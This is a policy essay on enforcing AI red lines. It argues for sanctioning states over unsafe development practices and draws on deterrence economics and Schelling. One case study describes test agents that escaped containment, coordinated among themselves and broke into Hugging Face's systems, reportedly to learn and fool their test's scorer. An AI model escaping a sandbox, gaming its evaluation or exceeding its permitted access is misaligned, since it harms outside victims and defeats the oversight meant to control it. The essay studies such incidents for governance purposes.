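# Punishing unsafe AI development practices instead of AI red-line crossings

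## Why punishing a crossing may not prevent one that no government chose

In AI policy, a red line is a limit on the behavior or use of AI systems that states declare nobody may pass. A crossing happens when an AI system does what a red line forbids, such as copying itself to outside servers without permission or breaking into a company's network. Red lines need enforcement, and the usual proposal is deterrence by punishment, in which one party threatens another with a penalty, such as sanctions or lost trade, to keep it from doing something forbidden. Between states, the simplest version would be a sanction on any country whose AI systems cross a red line.

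The threat of punishment suits some crossings much better than others. Sanctions might deter a government from handing nuclear launch authority to an AI system, because the government decides whether to do so. But an AI system that breaks into a company's network during a test may do so without its developers knowing, let alone any official in its home country. One proposed answer is to penalize states for the unsafe development practices that make such a crossing likely, before one happens.

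### What the proposed red lines forbid

Two prominent lists of red lines come from scientists and campaigners rather than from governments. The older is IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). IDAIS, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, brings together senior scientists from China, the United States and elsewhere, and at a meeting in Beijing they proposed five limits:

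- No AI system should have the ability to replicate or upgrade itself unless people expressly approve and help.
- None should take actions that unduly increase its own power and influence.
- None should substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction.
- None should be able to carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
- None should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about how likely, or how able, it is to cross the other four lines.

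Read literally, the limits on replication, cyberattack and deception forbid a model from having these abilities, not just from using them. A model can have such an ability for months before anything happens that could be punished.

The Global Call for AI Red Lines, a campaign that began at the United Nations in September 2025 and has the support of more than 300 prominent figures, asks governments to agree on red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. It endorses no particular line but gives examples of two kinds, uses and behaviors. The uses include mass surveillance and delegating nuclear launch decisions to AI. The behaviors include self-replication without human authorization and the lack of an off switch. What the campaign calls the termination principle would prohibit developing any system that people could not shut down immediately after losing control of it.

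The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines*, by the computer scientist Stuart Russell and other members of the Forum's council on the future of AI, proposes different remedies for limits on how people use AI and limits on how AI behaves. Limits on use restrict human conduct, and the law typically enforces such limits with penalties after the fact. Limits on behavior apply whether or not a person asked for the forbidden action, so Russell and colleagues thought they might also need requirements that apply in advance, such as design rules, licenses and certification. For high-stakes systems, they doubted that penalties after the fact would be enough. They were writing about companies, but their reasoning applies with more force to states, which are further removed from an AI system's behavior than companies are.

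### A threat needs a decision to change

A threat of punishment works by changing a decision. A government considering a banned weapon can weigh its value against the harm sanctions would do, and decide not to build it. Nobody makes that comparison before an unwanted crossing, because nobody in government is considering one. Officials set rules or decline to, a company decides how fast to move and what safeguards to run, its staff start a test, and a model does something that none of them intended.

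Even when a government does not choose a crossing, it decides beforehand whether to demand outside testing and secure containment, how hard to push its companies for speed, and how much power and staff to give its regulators. The threat of punishment can influence a government only through choices like these.

A threat to punish crossings can still help, because a far-sighted government would see that lax oversight today raises its chance of sanctions later, and would tighten oversight. But the strength of the threat is proportional to the probability that the government assigns to a crossing. It has to guess that probability, since it may never have seen a crossing and doesn't run the systems in which one would happen. The threat will have little effect on a government that sincerely believes its companies have their systems under control.

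### The attack on Hugging Face

The clearest example so far is from July 2026, when OpenAI was using a test named ExploitGym to measure how well two of its models could find and exploit security flaws. One model was GPT-5.6 Sol. The other, which did most of what followed, was a stronger research prototype that the company never intended to release, according to an update to its first disclosure (OpenAI, 2026). The models ran as agents, working through long tasks on their own with software tools, in an environment meant to keep them off the internet. Starting on July 8, the agents escaped that environment and reached the internet. By July 13, they had broken into parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, an American company that hosts models and datasets for AI researchers.

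Nobody had told the agents to attack anyone outside the test. METR and Redwood Research, two research organizations that studied the agents' transcripts at OpenAI's request, counted 1,200 agents on an improvised message board, 700 of which later joined the attack. The two organizations told Forlini (2026) that the attack's main purpose was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that the agents could trick it (*OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

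Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it, and announced it on July 16 without knowing whose model was responsible. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected its data. OpenAI's own monitoring flagged unusual activity on July 19, and on July 20 its staff found evidence that their own agents might be the attackers. OpenAI said so publicly on July 21.

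OpenAI had plenty of warning before the escape. In its August technical report, it traced the trouble to May, when agents in training began leaving notes for one another in a shared internal service. Around May 26, an internal team saw an agent using this message board and saw instances of unauthorized internet access. On June 27, a security tool flagged suspicious network activity. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run, but on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped. On July 4, the agents' activity knocked the shared service offline, and the next day responders found that someone had taken administrator-level control of it. They shut down that installation, revoked the agents' credentials and added new restrictions. The leaders responsible for incident response still had not understood what the messages between agents meant, and cyber tests resumed on July 7, one day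 before the escape.

Several safeguards were also missing, some on purpose. OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full abilities, so it ran the test without the filters that block dangerous cyber activity in its public products, and without the system that automatically reviews an agent's actions. This was reasonable, because a test can't measure much of a model's ability if the model keeps refusing. But safety then depended entirely on containment and monitoring, and both failed. When OpenAI later ran the review system on records from the incident, it flagged many of the dangerous actions. OpenAI also found that the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during the same test can drop more than a hundredfold when they run with the public ChatGPT product's instructions and software.

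OpenAI called the episode an outlier resulting from a "rare and unexpected confluence of events", but conceded that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. The claim that it was an outlier is hard to accept in full. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* reports that only a day before the disclosure, the company had described a separate case in which a pre-release model left its test environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub.

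Whether the attack counts as a crossing depends on which of two lists is used, neither of which binds any state. Russell and colleagues include a plain ban on breaking into computer systems, which the agents did. The IDAIS line requires serious financial loss or equivalent harm, so whether the attack crossed it is debatable.

### How governments reacted

The White House did little. According to Reuters' *Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue* (2026), Michael Kratsios, the president's technology adviser, was briefed and was monitoring the situation. When reporters asked President Trump about AI the following week, he said "I don't want to restrict" (The Daily Signal, *Trump Reveals if He’s Looking at AI Controls*).

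Congress took more interest. Within days Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, proposed a "kill switch" bill that provides for government-accredited auditors, according to a Reuters story posted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. The chairman and the senior minority member of a House cybersecurity subcommittee wrote to OpenAI that it had "seemingly failed to detect and disrupt this activity in real time", in a letter posted by the House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026). In September Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation, and Senator Chris Van Hollen asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information they needed to judge its models' safety, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026). They had little law to work with. At that point, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Congress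 had never defined an AI incident or specified how companies should report one or who should investigate, and existing state laws did not cover what happened at Hugging Face.

The European Union had more law in place, but it was less clear that the law applied. Its AI Office, which gained enforcement powers in August, sent requests for information to OpenAI, and to Anthropic over a separate incident in which one of its models got into three outside organizations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reported that the Commission's Henna Virkkunen said the requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the EU's AI Act covers a model that escapes while still in testing. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident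 Reporting*, judged that OpenAI's incident was reportable under the Act, but that future ones may not be.

All of these letters and requests went to companies, not to a state, probably in part because the models and their victim were both American, a point Sherman (2026) makes in passing in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*. If the agents had broken into a Chinese bank, the US government would have faced harder questions.

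### Moving the penalty from the event to the practices

If a treaty in force that summer had imposed sanctions on the United States for any break-in by an American AI system, it could not have changed a decision to attack Hugging Face, because no person made one. The decisions worth changing were all a company's: the advice to let the run continue on June 27, the restart on July 7, and the choice to test without the usual safeguards and with monitoring that missed the attack. The treaty would have affected those decisions only if the US government, fearing sanctions, had already made its companies work differently.

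An executive order of June 2 lets the US government review powerful new models for up to 30 days before they launch, under a framework that Fortune (2026) describes as voluntary. A prototype that its maker never plans to launch would seem to fall outside this review.

This imagined treaty uses a crossing-based penalty, which sanctions a state when a crossing occurs. A practice-based penalty would instead sanction a state for unsafe development practices, whether or not a crossing follows. Safety practices here are whatever developers and their regulators do to make a crossing less likely, including testing, containment, monitoring, security and incident reporting. Under a practice-based penalty, the United States could have faced sanctions in June, when agents under test had already reached the internet against the rules but Hugging Face had lost nothing. It could also have ended its exposure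 to sanctions by an ordinary act of government, such as ordering a halt to the tests until the containment held. The main attraction of a practice-based penalty is that it punishes a state for something its government decides.

Other proposals already contain parts of this idea. IDAIS wanted a country's access to global markets to depend on an international audit of whether its domestic AI regulations meet a common standard. A country with weak rules would lose access even if none of its systems had ever misbehaved, so this is effectively a practice-based penalty. The Global Call for AI Red Lines relies on national governments to license systems, order audits and punish violations within their own borders, and leaves open what should happen to a state that does this badly. Many of the questions officials asked OpenAI after July also concerned its conduct. *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging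 Face breach* (Kapko, 2026) reports that Hawley called its leadership's decisions "reckless". But officials asked these questions after the breach, and a practice-based penalty requires someone to examine a developer's conduct before anything goes wrong.

Punishing unsafe practices also requires someone to observe much more than punishing crossings does. To penalize a crossing, other states must know that a forbidden event occurred, that an AI system caused it, and which country is responsible for that system. Even that is difficult to establish. *Refining MAIM*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, criticizes a plan for states to deter each other's AI projects by threatening sabotage, partly because the plan's red lines are unclear and hard to monitor. In July, the victim detected the break-in without help, but the world learned whose models were behind it when OpenAI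 chose to announce it.

To penalize unsafe practices, other states need to know which safeguards were on inside the laboratory, what the alarms detected, who had the authority to stop a run, and whether they used it. They then have to estimate the risk from this information, which is itself difficult. Governments may not want to share the information. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* summarizes a meeting of 76 experts in London in December 2025. Participants urged regulators to measure whether companies follow their own published safety frameworks. They also expected governments and companies to cite national security and insist that superficial human oversight is enough.

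Disclosure in the July case was unusually good, but the outside review was still narrow. Forlini reported that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine only the events of July 7 to 13. The sightings in May, the alarm of June 27 and the compromise that responders found on July 5 all came earlier. They are the best evidence of how careful the company was being, but the public account of them is OpenAI's own.

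## How a penalty on risk changes a state's choice

A penalty for unsafe practices works only if other states can see inside laboratories, which is a demanding requirement. But such a penalty can be far smaller than one for crossing a red line and still deter. Simple arithmetic shows how much smaller, and when the difference matters.

### The arithmetic of deterrence

Suppose a government is deciding whether to let its AI companies cut back on safety for a year. Cutting back is worth G to the country because the companies save money and move faster. It also raises the probability of a red-line crossing during that year by Δp.

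Other states have threatened a crossing-based penalty of size S. Since they may miss a crossing or fail to trace it, let q be the probability that the penalty actually follows one. The government's expected penalty is the size of the penalty multiplied by the probability of suffering it. Cutting safety raises the expected penalty by Δp × q × S, and the threat deters if that increase is larger than the gain:

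Δp × q × S > G

Now suppose that other states threaten a practice-based penalty of size T, and that they would detect the unsafe practices and punish them with probability d. Nothing has to go wrong before this penalty falls, so Δp drops out. If careful states never suffer from false alarms, the condition is:

d × T > G

As an invented example, let G be $50 billion, Δp 0.03, q 0.5 and d 0.8. Cutting safety then raises the probability of a crossing-based penalty by only 0.03 × 0.5, or 0.015, so S must exceed about $3,333 billion to outweigh G, while T must exceed only $62.5 billion.

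S has to be about 53 times as large as T, mostly because Δp is small. A penalty that arrives in only three extra years out of a hundred has to be 33 times as large to make up for its rarity. The remaining factor of 1.6 comes from assuming that other states detect unsafe practices more reliably than they punish crossings. That assumption is open to doubt, but S would have to be larger than T even without it. If inspectors caught unsafe practices only one time in ten, T would have to exceed $500 billion, which is still less than a sixth of S. With these numbers, T can be smaller than S as long as inspectors catch more than 1.5% of violations.

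The example also assumes a risk-neutral government, which treats a certain loss of $1 billion the same as a 1% chance of losing $100 billion. A risk-averse government would fear the rare, ruinous penalty more, so a smaller S would be enough to deter it, while a risk-seeking government would fear it less and require a larger S.

### When the two penalties are equivalent

In principle, other states could set S at 53 times T, and the government would face the same expected penalty either way. Economists who study law have long used this adjustment for fines. If the police catch one polluter in ten, a fine of ten times the harm makes the expected fine equal to the harm.

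The same literature calls the two approaches harm-based and act-based sanctions. Shavell (1993), in *The Optimal Structure of Law Enforcement*, classified methods of enforcement by the type of sanction, the stage at which it applies and who applies it. A harm-based sanction applies only once harm has occurred, such as making a hotel pay after a fire. An act-based sanction applies to the dangerous act whether or not harm follows, such as fining a hotel for having no sprinklers. Garoupa and Obidzinski, in *The Scope of Punishment*, found that the two deter risk-neutral offenders equally well in a simple model, but that act-based sanctions punish more people. *In Praise of Ex Ante Regulation*, an article in the *Vanderbilt Law Review*, gives broader conditions under which the timing of a rule would not matter: perfect information, fully rational actors, and complete markets for credit or insurance.

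Countries that impose trade sanctions lose trade too, so punishing more often costs them more. In the example, a government that cut safety every year regardless of the penalty would suffer the practice-based penalty in 80 years out of 100, and the crossing-based penalty for its extra crossings in one or two. But a crossing-based penalty large enough to deter also threatens states that did nothing wrong. If a careful state's AI systems still had a 1% chance of a crossing each year, a penalty of $3,333 billion would expose it to an expected loss of about $17 billion a year. Few governments would sign a treaty that exposed them to such a loss for a risk they might have no way to remove.

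The equivalence holds only if S can be as large as necessary and the government agrees with everyone else about the probabilities, and neither is true for AI red-line crossings.

### The ceiling on penalties

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, studied people and firms that cause more harm than they can pay for. Someone with $30,000 who faces a $100,000 liability will treat it as $30,000, because they have nothing more to lose. An electric utility with $100 million in assets might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses, and then spend too little on running it safely. In Shavell's model, a party whose assets are low enough takes no care at all. A penalty that is much too small may therefore fail to produce even a modest improvement.

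*Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law* (Shavell, 2003) gives an example with the same structure as the government's decision. An act brings someone a benefit of 50 and has a 10% chance of causing harm of 1,000. Punishing only the harm deters only people with assets of at least 500, since a 10% chance of losing 500 is an expected loss of 50. Punishing the act itself also deters people with as little as 50.

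States rarely run out of assets in this sense, but there is still a limit, M, to the damage other states can and will do to them. Even a complete trade embargo does finite damage, and the countries imposing it will lift it long before it does that much if it hurts them too much. A crossing-based penalty can therefore deter only gains smaller than Δp × q × M, while a practice-based penalty can deter gains up to d × M. If M were $500 billion, these limits would be $7.5 billion and $400 billion, so only the practice-based penalty would stop the government in the example from cutting safety for a gain of $50 billion.

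Penalizing states instead of companies already raises the largest possible penalty. One remedy Shavell considers is to make other parties liable as well, as the law does with employers when their staff cause an accident. This works to the extent that those parties have assets at stake and can control whoever creates the danger. A government is richer than any AI company and can regulate the companies on its territory. But the worst harm an AI system might do is also far larger than that of a car accident or an oil spill, so even the largest penalty on a state would fall short of it.

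### Why the threat loses force before a crossing

Delay further weakens a penalty on crossings. If a government cuts safety every year and each year adds a 3% chance of a crossing, the extra crossing takes 33 years on average to occur and has about an 11% chance of occurring within a four-year term. Sanctions would then take months or years to negotiate. By that time, the leaders who cut safety may have left office, and their successors would face the penalty. Sanctions for unsafe practices could arrive while the people responsible are still in charge.

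Difficulty of attribution lowers q. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) combines this problem with the ceiling on penalties. In the model, each party spends money on care until spending more would cost more than it saves in expected liability. Expected liability is the probability of an accident, times the probability that the victim sues, times the smaller of the harm and the party's assets. The alternative is a regulator who cannot tell the parties' risks apart and so requires them all to take the level of care that suits the average risk.

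Shavell then worked through a numerical example in which the harm from an accident ranged from $10,000 to $100,000, depending on the party. Liability did better than regulation when the parties had $80,000 each and faced a 90% chance of a lawsuit, and also at $70,000 and 65%. Regulation did better at $60,000 and 50%. Liability lost its advantage surprisingly early, since parties with $60,000 could still pay in full for more than half of the possible accidents. These numbers are invented, like those in the AI example, but whoever was responsible for a severe AI crossing would probably be able to pay for a smaller share of the harm and be less likely to face a lawsuit.

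In this model, the chance of a lawsuit is the same however much harm a party does. With AI, the threat of punishment might be least credible for the worst crossings. If an AI system crippled several countries' banks and power grids, those countries would have little capacity to organize sanctions, and after a large enough catastrophe there might be nobody left to impose them. A government would still have every reason to avoid a catastrophe that would destroy its own country, but it may count only its own country's share of the losses, and it will judge the probability for itself.

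That judgment may be the most serious problem, because deterrence depends on the government's own estimate of Δp. Suppose the true figure is 0.03 but the government, reassured by its companies, believes it is 0.003. S must then exceed $33 trillion, roughly what the United States produces in a year. If the government believes that the added risk is zero, no value of S is large enough. T stays at $62.5 billion in all these cases, because the government only has to believe that other states will catch it cutting safety.

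Shavell found something similar when the regulator in the model knew about a danger that the parties did not. Parties who underestimated the risk took even less care than before, and the case for regulation became stronger. In an example from Shavell's 2003 chapter, only the authorities know that an insecticide is carcinogenic, and they have less reason to step in early if they can inform its users. States should likewise share evidence about dangerous AI systems, since this takes little effort. But a government has reason to distrust a warning from a rival that would benefit if the government slowed down.

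### Watching inputs or watching outputs

A practice-based penalty shifts the job of estimating risk from the government that is cutting safety to the states that would punish it, and those states may estimate the risk badly.

In 1977 the economist Donald Wittman described the choice between regulating in advance and imposing liability afterward as a choice between monitoring inputs and monitoring outputs. On the road, speed is an input and a crash is an output. A crash is easy to notice and is some evidence that somebody was driving dangerously, but a speed reading means little unless you know what speed is safe on that road. For AI, the inputs are safety practices and the output is a red-line crossing.

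Shavell considers what happens when the authorities know less about a danger than the people creating it. If the authorities can't tell how likely anyone is to step on an exposed live wire, they will struggle to set the right penalty for leaving one exposed, and may do better to wait and punish the injury. This is a strong objection to states penalizing each other for unsafe practices, because a foreign inspector will almost always know less about a laboratory than the people who work there.

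The objection is weaker when insiders also misjudge the risk. OpenAI's on-call staff knew far more than any outsider on June 27, but they misjudged the alarm. Insiders know what is happening in a laboratory, but nobody has seen enough red-line crossings to know how often such events lead to one.

*Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) lists four considerations: knowledge, whether the responsible parties could pay for the harm, whether they might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run. The ceiling on penalties and the difficulty of attribution both favor punishing practices. Waiting for harm is usually cheaper, because most dangerous behavior never causes any. Shavell guesses that punishing all the careless behavior that can cause ordinary accidents would mean at least a thousand times as many cases. This matters much less for advanced AI, because only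 a few countries have companies at the frontier, though inspecting even one laboratory properly would be expensive and intrusive.

Safety regulators cope with what they don't know by regulating only what they can judge with some confidence. According to Shavell, they require hotels to install sprinklers but do not usually regulate how much wood is in the basement. Sprinklers are easy to check, and their benefits are easy to weigh against their cost. A practice-based penalty for AI could start the same way, with questions such as whether a test environment was cut off from the internet and whether anyone was monitoring the agents in it. A rule for judgment calls like the one on June 27 would be much harder to write.

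### A tax on risk or a standard with a fine

There are two ways to set a practice-based penalty. The first is a tax on risk. Other states estimate H, the harm that a crossing would do to everyone else, and charge the government H × Δp, where Δp is the probability of a crossing that it adds. If H is $2,000 billion and Δp is 0.03, the charge is $60 billion. Since inspectors detect the unsafe practices only 80% of the time, the other states would have to charge $75 billion to keep the expected payment at $60 billion. A government that gains $50 billion by cutting safety would then stop, while one that gains $80 billion would pay and carry on. An economist would call this the right result if the estimate of H was right.

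The alternative is a fixed standard with a fine. States agree on a set of required safety practices, and any government that lets its companies ignore them pays a fine that outweighs any plausible gain and does not buy permission to continue.

To set the tax, states need to know H and the Δp for every combination of practices they might find. They don't need to know G, because each government can compare the tax with its own gain. To set the standard, they need a rough idea of risk, harm and cost to decide which safeguards are worth requiring. To make the fine large enough, they also need an upper limit on G, which rivalry can push up. But once they have agreed on the standard, inspectors only have to check whether the government is enforcing it and don't have to quantify the risk each time.

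Economists have not found that either approach is always better. Shavell, discussing Martin Weitzman's earlier work on pollution, notes that an authority that knows too little can get a tax wrong as easily as a standard. In *Corrective Taxation versus Liability*, Shavell (2011) adds that a tax never reflects everything that affects the expected harm, whereas under liability a court only has to assess the harm that happened. Liability's weakness is again that some of those responsible escape it.

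A tax has the advantage of covering the risk that remains after a state has taken precautions. Shavell points out that safety rules don't charge for this risk, so they do nothing to discourage people from taking up a dangerous activity. A country that followed every rule in an AI treaty could double the number of dangerous experiments it runs, roughly doubling its risk, and owe nothing. Under a tax, it would pay for each experiment.

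A standard gives a stronger incentive to do what it requires, because a state that meets it avoids the penalty completely. Shavell shows how much this can help when penalties are capped. Under strict liability, a careful party still pays whenever it causes an accident, so care only makes payment less likely, whereas under a negligence rule care removes the liability. Some parties who can't afford to pay for all the harm they might do will therefore take proper care under the negligence rule but too little under strict liability. But a uniform standard suits only the average case. In Shavell's numerical example, parties who could cause less than $55,000 of harm had to spend too much on care, and those who could cause more were allowed to spend too little.

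For AI red lines, a standard is probably a better starting point than a tax. A tax would let a rich state pay for a higher chance of crossing a line that it had agreed nobody may cross. It would also require rival governments to agree on H and Δp, and any change in either number would change the tax by billions of dollars. States might still add some of the tax's flexibility by fining serious violations more heavily than minor ones, so that a government far below the standard benefits from improving even if it doesn't fully comply.

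### Pricing the risk of virus research

The most detailed proposal for charging people for a small chance of a catastrophe comes from biology. In 2012, research groups created strains of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between mammals. Supporters said such "gain-of-function" experiments would help the world prepare for a pandemic, and critics feared that a laboratory accident would start one. The US government paused funding for such work and commissioned a study of its risks and benefits. The study estimated the risk of accidents numerically but could describe the benefits only in words, so the risks could not be subtracted from the benefits.

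*Beyond risk-benefit analysis* (Cotton-Barratt, Farquhar and Snyder-Beattie, 2016) proposed that someone independent estimate the expected damage from a project, and that the project's budget include that amount as a cost. In an invented example, an experiment with a 1 in 10,000 chance of starting a pandemic that would cost $10 trillion would be charged $1 billion. The scientists who award grants would then judge, as they do now, whether the research was worth its full cost. Laboratories would also have a reason to look for safer ways of answering the same question.

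One way to set the price is to make laboratories liable for any accident, whether or not they were negligent, and to require them to buy insurance. The insurance is necessary because no university could pay for a pandemic, which is the problem Shavell described. An insurer has its own money at stake, so it has a reason to estimate the risk accurately. But a bad pandemic could kill hundreds of millions of people and would bankrupt even the largest insurers, so the law would have to cap the liability. The market would also be small, and the risk is hard to model.

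The other way is for a public body to estimate the risk and charge laboratories before they begin. It would convert deaths into money using the value of a statistical life, which is based on how much people will pay for small reductions in their risk of dying. This is effectively a practice-based tax. Nobody has to trace an outbreak to a laboratory, because the laboratory has already paid. The weakness, as Cotton-Barratt and colleagues acknowledge, is that the body loses nothing if its estimates are wrong, and politicians or researchers may press it to change them.

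*Pricing Externalities to Balance Public Risks and Benefits of Research* (Farquhar, Cotton-Barratt and Snyder-Beattie, 2017), their revised version, includes an example of how liability can fail even when the source of an accident is known. In 2007, foot-and-mouth disease escaped at Pirbright in England because of poorly maintained drains. Prosecutors could not seek damages because they could not show that any particular party had been negligent, so the government, farmers and consumers bore the cost. Liability could fail in the same way if an AI red-line crossing followed from small mistakes by several teams.

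The US Price-Anderson Act of 1957 capped nuclear operators' liability for accidents, made that liability strict, and required operators to buy as much insurance as the market would sell. Under later amendments, they must jointly cover more than $10 billion beyond what their individual insurance pays. But they don't have to set this money aside in advance, so the whole industry carries a large uninsured risk, as Farquhar and colleagues observe.

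Both versions of the proposal warn against punishing laboratories that report accidents and near misses. Farquhar and colleagues suggest leaving recent accidents out of the official estimates, or forbidding insurers to raise premiums because of them. A penalty on states would need a similar protection, because a government that faced sanctions over disclosures like OpenAI's would have a strong reason to stop its companies from making them.

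The proposal differs from a penalty on states because a government that funds research can refuse a grant to a laboratory that doesn't pay, while no one has that kind of power over a major state. Pielke's *How to Regulate Gain-of-Function Research* suggests that governments agree to permit risky pandemic research only if private insurers will cover it, perhaps as part of a global pandemic treaty. Each government would then enforce the rule at home. A similar rule for the most dangerous AI experiments might amount to a ban, since insurers could not cover a global pandemic or a global AI catastrophe.

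### Putting a figure on the harm

Insurers already price events that are rare and hard to predict. Farquhar and colleagues mention terrorism, cyberattacks and harm to patients in clinical trials. For years, the US government has required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and Carpenter (2026) argues in *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* that it should do the same for the most severe AI risks. This would at least give governments loss estimates to argue about for specific scenarios, such as a cyberattack on a payment system. But those estimates wouldn't show how likely each scenario is.

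For AI, the calculation depends most on the likelihood of the worst outcomes. Suppose that nearly every crossing does $1 billion of damage, but a few become catastrophes costing $100 trillion. If one crossing in a thousand is catastrophic, the average harm is about $101 billion, nearly all of it from the rare catastrophe. With Δp at 0.03, the tax on cutting safety would be about $3 billion, and a government that gains $50 billion would pay it. If one crossing in fifty is catastrophic, the tax is about $60 billion, and the same government would stop cutting safety. No one has the data to say which rate is closer to the truth. Two well-informed experts could easily disagree by that much, and each government would prefer the experts whose estimate suited it.

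Some losses also have no sensible price. The value of a statistical life is useful for weighing small risks to a few people, for example when deciding whether to build a safer road junction. But multiplying it by eight billion does not give a meaningful cost for human extinction, and there is no standard way to price a permanent loss of human control over AI.

A standard with a fine is much less sensitive to these disagreements. In the worked example, the fine has to exceed $62.5 billion whether a crossing would cost $2 trillion or $200 trillion, because that minimum depends only on the government's gain and its chance of being caught. States would still need to decide which safeguards are worth requiring, but they can do so by agreeing only on a lower limit for the harm. If they agree that a crossing would cost at least $2 trillion on average, then preventing an added 3% chance of one is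 worth at least $60 billion, which is more than the $50 billion the government gains by cutting safety.

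## Schelling on threats that work through probability

Nuclear strategists have worked with threats based on probability since the Cold War, so punishing a state for a risk when nothing has gone wrong is less odd than it may seem. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) asked how a country could use a punishment so terrible that nobody would believe the threat of it. Part of the answer was to threaten only a chance of the punishment. Some of this reasoning applies to unsafe AI development, but the most famous part, in which a country frightens its opponent by creating a danger that both of them share, mostly doesn't.

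### A fraction of a threat

Someone who makes a promise bears the burden of fulfilling it when it succeeds, whereas someone who makes a threat bears the burden of carrying it out when it fails. A threat can fail because the threatener misjudges what the target wants, the message doesn't get through, or the target is unable to comply. This risk of failure is the main reason to keep threats small. In the chapter "Randomization of Promises and Threats", Schelling therefore considers threatening to punish with a probability, π, that is less than one.

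Let G be what the target gains by defying the threat and getting away with it, and let L be how much worse off it is if the threatener punishes it. The condition for deterrence has the same form as before:

π × L > G

The threatener wants π to be as low as this condition allows, because its expected loss from a failed threat rises with π. That loss is P × π × C, where P is the probability that the threat fails for reasons unrelated to its size and C is what the threatener loses by punishing.

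Suppose a country would gain $10 billion by breaking a rule, and punishment would leave it $50 billion worse off than getting away with it. Then π, the probability of punishment, must exceed 20% to deter it. Suppose also that the country's neighbor values compliance at $10 billion, that punishing would cost the neighbor $60 billion, and that any threat has a 20% chance of failing. If the neighbor threatens certain punishment, it has an 80% chance of gaining $10 billion and a 20% chance of losing $60 billion, for an average loss of $4 billion, so it would do better to make no threat. If it threatens a 25% chance of punishment, its average result is a gain of $5 billion.

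In this model, π can be a probability, but Schelling notes that it could equally be the share of the maximum punishment that the threatener will impose for certain, such as a quarter of the fine or a quarter of the lashes. Chance is useful when a punishment is hard to divide, like a grenade or a nuclear war. Trade sanctions are easy to divide, since a government can set a 5% tariff instead of threatening a chance of an embargo. States can therefore scale down a penalty for unsafe AI development without relying on chance, though they still have reason to threaten no more than they need.

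A penalty for crossing red lines is also a lottery, but a badly designed one. Schelling's threatener chooses the probability π, whereas states that punish crossings can adjust only the size of the penalty. Their probability of punishing depends on accidents and poor detective work, and was only 1.5% in the earlier worked example.

The advice to keep threats small depends on knowing what would deter the target. Schelling's simple model applies when there are two kinds of burglar, those who steal for money and would be deterred by a modest threat, and those who steal for fun, whom no threat would deter. If burglars instead differ by degrees, each reduction in the threat means a few more will steal. Other states can only estimate what a government gains by cutting safety. If their estimate is as likely to be too low as too high, a fine set just above it will fail to deter about half the time.

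Threats can also be carried out by mistake. A watchdog that is quicker to bite trespassers will probably bite more innocent passers-by, and Schelling models this by making the chance of punishing a compliant target proportional to π. If the dog makes enough mistakes, there may be no level of threat worth making. Inspectors make the same kind of mistake when they wrongly find unsafe practices in a careful state. A smaller penalty makes each false alarm less damaging, and probably makes careful states more willing to sign the treaty.

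### Letting a crisis get out of hand

The chapter "The Threat That Leaves Something to Chance" is about a punishment that would destroy the threatener too. Schelling writes that you normally have to threaten that you will act, because saying that you may act admits that you still have a choice. An opponent can then guess that you would choose not to destroy yourself. The exception is a danger that neither side fully controls. In a crisis, both militaries go on alert, and a false alarm or a panicking officer might start a war that neither government wants. Soviet leaders could doubt that the United States would ever choose nuclear war over a minor act of aggression, but still worry that the aggression would make one more likely.

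Brinkmanship is the deliberate use of this danger. Schelling describes the brink as "a curved slope" that gets steeper and more slippery on the way down, where nobody can be sure how much riskier the next step is. He rejects the picture of a cliff edge where a person can stand firmly and decide whether to jump. He returned to the subject in "The Manipulation of Risk", a chapter of *Arms and Influence* (1966), with the example of two climbers chained together near a precipice. Neither can credibly threaten to jump, but either can frighten the other by moving closer to the drop. *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship* (Hymans, Pauly and colleagues, 2023) describes the simplest version of the theory, in which the less determined climber eventually gives in.

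To create this kind of pressure, a government has to do something that leaves everybody less sure of keeping control, such as sending troops into a disputed area. It can't just announce that it was 2% ready for all-out war yesterday and is 7% ready today. Schelling's purest example is an imaginary black box containing a roulette wheel, which spins once a day and starts a nuclear war if the wrong number comes up. The box keeps running until the opponent meets a demand, and its owner can't switch it off.

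The box creates a hazard, meaning a probability per unit of time that a disaster occurs if it hasn't already. Schelling compares a 1% risk of disaster each week to steady damage equal to 1% of the disaster each week. But the risk accumulates for both sides, to about 10% after ten weeks and 41% after a year. The tactic therefore makes sense only if the opponent can comply quickly.

### Who creates the risk

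These arguments involve different probabilities. π is the chance that punishment follows defiance. The slope involves the chance that a dispute escalates into a war neither side chose. A practice-based penalty responds to the chance that an AI system crosses a red line, which might happen even when no states are in dispute.

Practice-based penalties also differ from brinkmanship in who creates the danger. In brinkmanship, the country making the demand creates it, and much of the pressure on the other side comes from being exposed to it. With a practice-based penalty, the target has created the danger, usually for commercial or military reasons and without meaning to frighten anyone, and other states penalize it until it stops. In one of Schelling's examples, a driver speeds up until an armed hitchhiker throws away the gun, whereas a practice-based penalty is closer to an ordinary speeding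 fine.

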